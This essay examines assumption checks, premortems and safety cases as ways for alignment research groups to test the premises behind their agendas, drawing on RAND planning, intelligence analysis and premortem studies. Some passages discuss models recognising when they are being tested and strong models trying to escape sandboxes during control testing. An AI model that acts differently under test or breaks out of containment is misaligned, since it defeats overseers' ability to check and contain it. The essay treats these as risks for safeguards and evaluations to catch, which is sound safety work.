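The rule is weak because it depends on what counts as "plausible". A group that thinks capabilities could jump at any time will find every slow preparation overdue, and the rule gives it no way to choose which to begin first. When there are too many possible failures to plan for, Dewar and colleagues suggest comparing the cost of planning for each one with its risk. They estimate risk by multiplying the assumption's importance by its chance of failing, but for premises about future AI, that chance is a guess.

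### When an agenda is ready for a check

An assumption check can also come too early. Dewar and colleagues applied their method to an Army programme for modernising equipment when the plan was still a ranked list of everything worth doing, with no limit on cost. The results were disappointing because the list covered almost anything that could happen, so the assumptions they found were very general. If money had really been unlimited, even the ranking would have made no difference, since the Army would have bought everything.

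After officials had fitted the list to a budget and the responsible agencies had adjusted it, the plan reflected a much narrower view of what would matter. Dewar and colleagues then considered it ready for a check, since it did not need to be detailed, only close to something the Army would carry out. If an organisation pays for tanks but not helicopters, it is making an assumption about what kind of war it will fight, even if nobody has written that assumption down.

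An early research agenda can look a lot like the Army's first list. A group might call interpretability, monitoring and better training methods promising and propose to pursue all three. If asked for its assumptions, it could say that each approach may help, which is hard to dispute but not very useful. Its real assumptions show when it has to divide staff and computing power and decide what to drop.

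| Choice | What the group must believe for the choice to make sense |
|---|---|
| Five of six researchers work on one deception detector | The detector has a good chance of working on later models |
| Most of the testing budget goes on the finished model, with little for earlier stages of training | Nothing dangerous will happen before training ends |
| The group drops a slow theoretical project | Powerful AI may arrive before the theory is ready |

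Shah and colleagues made a choice much like the third. They note that some approaches could give more general theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time, so they focus on safeguards that developers can quickly add to current training methods. They also leave the novel risks of superintelligence for future work. The premise of continuity makes this exclusion reasonable, so the exclusion shows how much the plan depends on that premise. A plan meant to cover systems at every capability level would have hidden this dependence.

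Groups doing open-ended research often make their hard choices gradually, for example when they hire for a particular skill, reserve computing power for a large experiment or end a project. Each choice is a good occasion for a short check of the premises it depends on. A group that has not yet made any such choices can instead imagine losing half its budget and decide what to keep.

This condition seems to conflict with the evidence that people judge premises more fairly before they have committed themselves. A group can meet the condition before committing itself by running the check on a draft budget. By then it has had to choose, but it has not yet hired anyone or told its funders. If it waited until the following year, its premises would be slightly clearer, but its members would be much less willing to question them.

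### Safety cases

A research group can skip an assumption check, or do one and ignore the result. A safety case makes both harder. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to build as well as to release.

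An assumption check and a safety case differ mainly in who has to prove what. In an assumption check, reviewers look for a premise that could be false, and the plan goes ahead if they find none. In a safety case, the developer has to support every premise on which the conclusion depends, so an untested premise is a gap in the argument. That gap can block the project if someone has the authority to stop it.

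OpenAI has proposed giving people that authority. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce a safety case, a structured set of safety documentation, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review the safety case and that each could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case and any incident, including in their performance reviews.

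The proposal includes something close to a signpost with an action attached. Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this would block further progress. With such a threshold, a developer would know when to stop relying on tests that find no problems. But the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's use inside or outside the company.

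A safety case for the next training run would also have to address continuity, the assumption that the new model will not be far more capable than those already tested. Suppose a developer claims that its sandbox will hold the new model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a test that could support this claim, in which teams of the company's strongest models try to escape from its sandboxes or reach the internet. If they fail, the sandbox probably holds models of that strength, but the developer has to assume continuity to conclude that it will hold the next one. The September proposal would reduce the capability gap by using versions of the model saved during the training run, so the developer would have to assume continuity only from one saved version to the next.

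OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal, but doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". OpenAI is doubting something very close to Google DeepMind's premise. Both companies could be right if general capabilities rise smoothly but the behaviour that comes with them does not change smoothly. Developers could then forecast test scores well and still be unable to write a convincing safety case for the next model.

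By November 2026, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. thezvi was unsure whether the September proposal would be enough but thought fully implementing it would put developers far ahead of current practice. Much depends on whether reviewers employed by the company will use their veto to stop its runs.

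People who write a safety case also want a particular conclusion, so they can easily fill a gap with a plausible argument. The Ariane engineers had a reason for every variable they left unprotected. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend stress-testing an argument's key assumptions, ideally with people who did not develop the safeguards. For protection against misuse, they would give these testers advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers.

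Critics can also supply premises that a company left out. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi questions whether people will stay involved in decisions that AI systems can make without them. OpenAI may design its products to keep people involved, but competitors would gain by removing anyone who no longer contributes. A safety case that relies on a person to review an alarm therefore also relies on companies continuing to pay that person.

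### Premises that nobody can conceive

Neither an assumption check nor a safety case can cover a premise that nobody can think of. The exercise with ten questions about the future has the same limit, since experts can ask only about changes they can imagine. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that planning under great uncertainty is only as good as the planners' insight and care.

Sometimes people can state a premise but cannot imagine how it could be false. A chemist reviewing Prout's hypothesis in 1850 could have stated that all atoms of an element weigh the same, because John Dalton had said so decades earlier. But he knew of no way it could be false, so he would probably have judged it safe and returned to the problem of impure samples. An alignment group could likewise list a premise about how models represent information and see no reason to doubt it, because the research that would give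 them one has not been done yet.

Hedges can still offer some protection if they do not depend on knowing which premise will fail. The ability to stop a training run is useful whatever has gone wrong, and so is a sandbox built much stronger than seems necessary. Safeguards that work in very different ways are less likely to fail together, even from a cause that nobody foresaw. All of these depend on someone noticing the problem in time to respond.

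## Whether checks work, and whether operational plans need them less

In the invented example of a five-year agenda, a check had to catch about 3% of false premises to break even, or about 29% with less favourable numbers. Real checks may or may not catch that many. Researchers have tested checks on students, engineers, army cadets and intelligence analysts, but have rarely counted how many false premises the checks caught.

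### What would count as proof

Dewar and colleagues at RAND never claimed to have shown that Assumption-Based Planning works. They wrote that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method. Following one plan for years doesn't prove it either, because nobody knows how the organisation would have done with a different plan. A fair comparison needs a competing plan running in parallel. They settled for asking whether planners find the method useful, and by that standard they called it a success, since Army planners had used it for doctrine and personnel. They considered its value outside the Army promising but undecided.

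This is a weak test because a method can make people feel better prepared without helping them find a false premise. Planners who never learn which premises were false can't tell whether it helped.

A stronger test would probably need more alignment agendas than the field will have. Suppose assumption checks raised the share of agendas that succeed from 30% to 45%, a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 160 agendas that used checks and 160 that did not, and would have to wait for all 320 to succeed or fail. Most experiments therefore measure what researchers can observe in an afternoon, such as how many reasons for failure participants think of and how confident they feel afterwards.

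### More reasons and less confidence

The most widely repeated figure in favour of premortems is 30%. In a 2007 article, Gary Klein cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington for the claim that imagining an event has already occurred increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. But according to Collins in *The premortem*, people in the study who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, and the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

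The word "correctly" makes a big difference. Suppose a group can name ten ways its deception detector might fail, and thirteen after a premortem. The longer list is no more likely to help the group find the flaw that will make the agenda fail if that flaw is still missing from it, or if the three additions are variations on the first ten.

Premortems affect confidence more consistently. Collins describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins in which 178 students, under five conditions, assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem, in which students imagined that the plan had already failed, lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. After the students thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

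Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who assessed a university's plan for changing email passwords after a possible security breach. The premortem lowered confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task did. In a second experiment, 43 students did a premortem either alone or in a group. There was no detectable difference in the effect on confidence, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one.

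Lowering people's confidence helps only if they were overconfident. Suppose 70% of a group's premises are true and the group gives each one a 90% chance. A premortem that lowered every estimate by 20 percentage points would leave the group well calibrated on average. If the group had started at 70%, the same premortem would make it underconfident. The group wouldn't learn which premises are false in either case, because every estimate would fall by the same amount.

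Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports a side effect that could make a check miss the most important premises. She worked with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer on four studies with 2,345 participants in total, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem, in which they imagined failing, while others imagined success, imagined an outcome without knowing whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it also led people to blame their imagined failures on causes outside their control, such as bad luck, more than on their own skill or effort. The premortem did not affect whether they took action to improve their results.

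These participants were thinking about personal predictions and goals, so the effect may be weaker in a team reviewing a shared plan. Still, a research group could easily make the same mistake. If asked why its agenda failed, it might say that funding ran out or that a competitor moved too fast. Both are real risks, but the group can name them without doubting the detector. Whoever runs the exercise could also ask the group to imagine that it had all the time and money it wanted, and to explain why the approach still failed.

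### Checks scored against a known answer

The experiment that comes closest to measuring sensitivity used a real project whose problems the researchers already knew. Collins reports that Gallop and Bischoff (2016) randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team learned either to do a premortem or to brainstorm, then had 45 minutes to find risks and recommend changes in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse.

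A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more high-quality risks, defined as those scoring above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. They were also better at finding "black swans", the hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic risks that people had missed in the real project. Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, explains that unidentified risks matter because a project implicitly accepts them without anyone managing them.

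This result is encouraging because the list could be checked against the original project instead of relying on anyone's opinion of it. But the study used only one scenario, and the teams had experience of engineering programmes. It compared premortems with brainstorming, so it doesn't show how much either method adds to what experienced engineers would notice anyway.

*Premortem light* (2016) reports a trial that measured how well forty-eight trainee officers at Michigan Tech performed on six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a short premortem for half the challenges and its usual way of evaluating plans for the other half. With the premortem, teams made better plans, made fewer errors, and were less likely to fixate on one approach, without taking longer overall. However, this is evidence about operational plans, because the teams could carry out each plan and see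 the result during the exercise.

Intelligence agencies have relied on structured techniques far more than they have tested them. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, tested one of these techniques, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which analysts rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. They then add up only the negative ratings and rank the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as most likely. A hypothesis with four ratings of 2 and one of −2 therefore ranks below one with three zeros, a 1 and a −1, although the first has much more evidence in its favour.

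Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British analysts either to learn and use this technique or to work however they liked. The analysts estimated the probability that a detainee belonged to each of four tribes. They knew how common each tribe was and how often its members had each of 12 characteristics, so the researchers could compare their answers with probabilities calculated from the same information. Analysts who used the technique were better at judging which characteristics were informative, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate than the control group's.

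Simple arithmetic helped much more. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. An alignment group could similarly ask ten researchers to estimate separately how likely a premise is to hold, then average the answers. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not any optimism that all ten share.

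This result shows that a sensible-looking procedure can become standard practice without improving accuracy. It doesn't show that assumption checks fail, because Analysis of Competing Hypotheses is not an assumption check. In *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (2018), Chang, Berdini and colleagues, including Mandel, warned that techniques meant to reduce bias might increase inconsistency, because analysts carry out loosely defined steps in different ways. An assumption check has the same weakness, since two careful reviewers could list quite different premises for the same plan.

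The evidence on key assumptions checks is thinner. In a 2016 RAND pilot study, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce reviewed 63 intelligence documents. Eighteen visibly used some structured technique, and these generally covered a wider range of outcomes than the rest. The reviewers did not measure the documents' accuracy. Analysts had also chosen when to use a technique, and may have done so mostly for questions that already seemed to have several possible answers.

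One of the CIA documents rested largely on an assumptions check. Its analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each, they weighed the evidence on both sides, noted what they didn't know, considered what would follow if the assumption was wrong, and looked for signs that it had once been true but no longer was. Artner and colleagues thought this helped the analysts discuss several plausible outcomes. The check appears careful, but nobody can say whether the analysts doubted the right assumptions without knowing the eventual outcome.

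Earlier experiments produced mixed results. Artner and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two trials but had little effect in the other. They also cite research in which appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in their preferred hypothesis. People who have heard and dismissed an objection may feel they have tested their view.

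None of these studies followed a research programme for several years and recorded which of its premises failed. At best, they show that imagining failure can help experienced people find serious risks in a familiar kind of plan within an hour. We can only guess whether it would also help people check premises about AI systems that nobody has built.

### Why research might need checks more

RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning mainly for mid- and long-term defence planning, so alignment researchers do not have to adapt it for longer work.

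Dewar and colleagues at RAND thought their method was more useful the further ahead an organisation planned or the more uncertainty it faced, and the closer the planners were to the top of the organisation. They based this view on two kinds of uncertainty, about means and about goals. When the Army plans for next month, it knows its goals and can predict conditions fairly well, so it mostly has to choose the means. When it plans more than fifty years ahead, even the goals are unclear. For short-range plans, simpler methods such as extending a trend might work as well and take less effort.

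But plans that look further ahead aren't always more uncertain. For decades, American planners could reasonably expect the Soviet Union to remain the main threat for another 10 to 20 years. After the Soviet collapse, they faced basic uncertainty over much shorter periods, and the Army began to consider using the method for mid-range and even short-range plans. So a two-week evacuation from a country on the edge of civil war may need an assumption check more than a ten-year road repair programme does.

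RAND's claim is a judgement based on experience, and nobody has measured it. Dewar and colleagues argue that assumptions are more likely to fail when the future is more uncertain, so finding a false one is more useful. This reasoning is incomplete because they do not show that planners are equally good at finding false assumptions in those conditions.

McGrath and MacMillan's 1995 article on discovery-driven planning makes the related argument that an established business can plan largely from experience, while a new venture has to assume far more than it knows. One of their examples is Euro Disney, which opened near Paris in 1992. Its planners assumed, from experience with other Disney parks, that guests would stay in its hotels for an average of four days. Guests stayed only two, partly because the new park had far fewer rides. Asking what the four-day figure depended on might have revealed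 the problem before the park opened.

Alignment research also involves many more assumptions than established facts, so this argument supports checking its premises. But managers who use discovery-driven planning also link each assumption on their list to a milestone where the venture will test it, and they commit more money only as they learn. If no milestone can test a premise about future AI, the group can still list it but can't use the part of the method that would turn assumptions into knowledge.

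### Why operations might need them as much

Operational plans can also depend on premises that go untested for years. Suppose a company copies its records every night and the software reports success each time. The plan assumes that staff can restore the records from these copies, but nobody has tried. If the main system fails once every ten years on average, the company will wait an average of ten years for feedback on that premise, more than twice the 51 months in the invented alignment example. The plan produces results every day, but they would be the same if the premise were false. The isolation failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were similarly hard to see from routine results.

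A check on the backup plan also takes much less insight than a check on an alignment agenda. Someone only has to ask whether anyone has ever restored a copy, and the company can find out that afternoon. That check could prevent a disaster, while three months of discussion about a future AI model might only produce a clearly stated doubt. The operational check could easily be the better use of a company's limited time.

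Operations teams are also more likely to learn whether their checks work. EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, looked into premortems after people on its risk management team said the technique greatly improved risk identification. It gathered data on several years of use to help decide whether to recommend premortems.

A company that completes enough short projects might discover 20 false premises in a year. If its checks had caught six of them, it would estimate the checks' sensitivity at 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 54%. It could then change the checks and see whether they catch more of the next 20. An alignment group that discovered one false premise every two years would need 40 years to get an equally rough estimate.

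This kind of scoring needs a written record. Gustafson's *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* lists such a record among the benefits of structured techniques, because reviewers can compare an assessment with later events and help analysts improve. But a record can also make people less candid. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) were concerned that the results of a premortem in government might leak and weaken support for a strategy, or that participants might use the exercise to water the strategy down, so they held theirs quietly in a trusted group and wrote nothing down.

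An alignment group may have similar worries about its funders. It could compromise by keeping a private, dated list of its assumptions and agreeing in advance when to open and score it. If it keeps no list, people will later find it easy to remember having doubted whichever assumption failed.

Operational planners also have an advantage over alignment researchers because they know more about their subject. War on the Rocks' *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* argues that generic methods such as the key assumptions check are no substitute for expertise, because they don't help an analyst interpret reports from an unfamiliar political system. Nobody yet has that kind of expertise about AI systems much more capable than today's, and improving the format of the check won't supply it.

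### Measuring a check without waiting for the future

Alignment researchers could still learn something about their checks fairly soon, for example by copying the torpedo experiment. Reviewers could receive old research proposals in their original form, some with a premise that later proved false and some whose main premises held up. The organisers would count how often the reviewers picked out the false premise and how often they rejected a sound one. They would have to choose cases the reviewers didn't recognise, since few people in the field could now read a 2023 proposal about sparse autoencoders without remembering what happened.

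Another way is to have two groups list a plan's premises independently and compare the lists. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two separate catches.

Estimated total = (premises on list A × premises on list B) / premises on both lists

If one group lists 20 premises, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The two lists contain 25 different premises, so about five are probably missing from both. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change a premise's chance of being on the other. In practice, obvious premises tend to appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither, so the real number missing is probably higher. Two groups trained in the same way could list exactly the same premises and both miss an important one.

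Neither exercise would show how well a check works on the premises that matter most for future AI. The old proposals would all contain premises that someone eventually tested, and comparing lists wouldn't measure whether people correctly judge the premises they list. But a check that performed badly even on these easier tasks would be hard to recommend for harder ones.

### Spending the same hours on better feedback

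A group with three spare researcher-months could build a better test instead of reviewing its assumptions. Raymond Arnold, who later ran the puzzle-game workshop, argued for putting feedback first in "Feedbackloop-first Rationality" (2023). He wanted people to improve their thinking by deliberately practising on problems with checkable answers, such as physics puzzles, before working up to fields like alignment, where feedback is poor. Moving to those fields may be the hardest part, since his own calibration skill transferred poorly.

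Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied a similar idea directly to research when it set its two-week target for evidence.

We can compare the two uses of time using the invented agenda from earlier. Its premise had a 30% chance of being false, six people worked on it, and weak tests every 24 months would take about 51 months on average to expose a false premise. If the group built a test it could run every 12 months, with a 40% chance of exposing a false premise each time, the average would fall by 23.2 months, to about 28. That would save 0.3 × 6 × 23.2, or about 42 researcher-months on average, before subtracting the time spent on the new test.

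But the attempt to build the test might fail. The table shows how good an assumption check would have to be to save as much as that attempt, if both cost the same.

| Chance of managing to build the better test | Expected saving, before costs | Sensitivity a check needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33 researcher-months | about 36% |
| 50% | 21 researcher-months | about 23% |
| 20% | 8 researcher-months | about 9% |
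| 5% | 2 researcher-months | about 2% |

If the group has an even chance of building the test, it should probably try, because a check would have to catch 23% of false premises to do as well, and nobody has shown that a check on a research agenda catches that many. If the chance is only 5%, even a fairly poor check does better than trying to build the test. But each option takes three researcher-months. In the last row, trying to build the test saves less time than it takes, and the check saves more only if it catches over about 3% of false premises.

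A group has to know which premise a test is for, so the two activities can work together, although the table treats them as rivals. Suppose an agenda has ten premises, one of them is false, and the group can test only three. If it chooses at random, it has a 30% chance of testing the false one. If a quick check ranks the false premise among the three most doubtful 60% of the time, testing those three doubles the chance.

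The check can be much less accurate if the group uses it only to decide which premises to test than if the group acts on its verdict alone. The group needs enough evidence to justify a test, not enough to conclude that a premise is false. A false alarm also does less harm, because the group wastes one test instead of abandoning a sound agenda.

Researchers can also waste effort by building feedback loops without checking their assumptions. For example, if sparse autoencoder researchers had found a faster way to measure reconstruction error, they would have learned no more about whether their tool was useful.

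Analysts can also list their assumptions instead of testing them. Artner and colleagues noticed that many documents from the National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for senior US officials, listed their key assumptions near the start but offered no alternative hypotheses. Readers therefore couldn't see what would follow if an assumption was wrong. In one memo that relied on a questionable assumption, the reviewers thought it would have helped to weigh the evidence for and against the assumption and briefly explore what would follow if it were false.

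An alignment group runs the same risk when it publishes its assumptions and then carries on as before. To avoid this, it could attach a next step and a date to each important assumption.

Some premises can't be tested until a future system exists, but the group can still prepare the test. If the group assumes that later models will represent lies the same way current ones do, it could arrange access to the next model and have the detector ready to run as soon as training ends. Otherwise the premise could stay on the list for years after it became testable.
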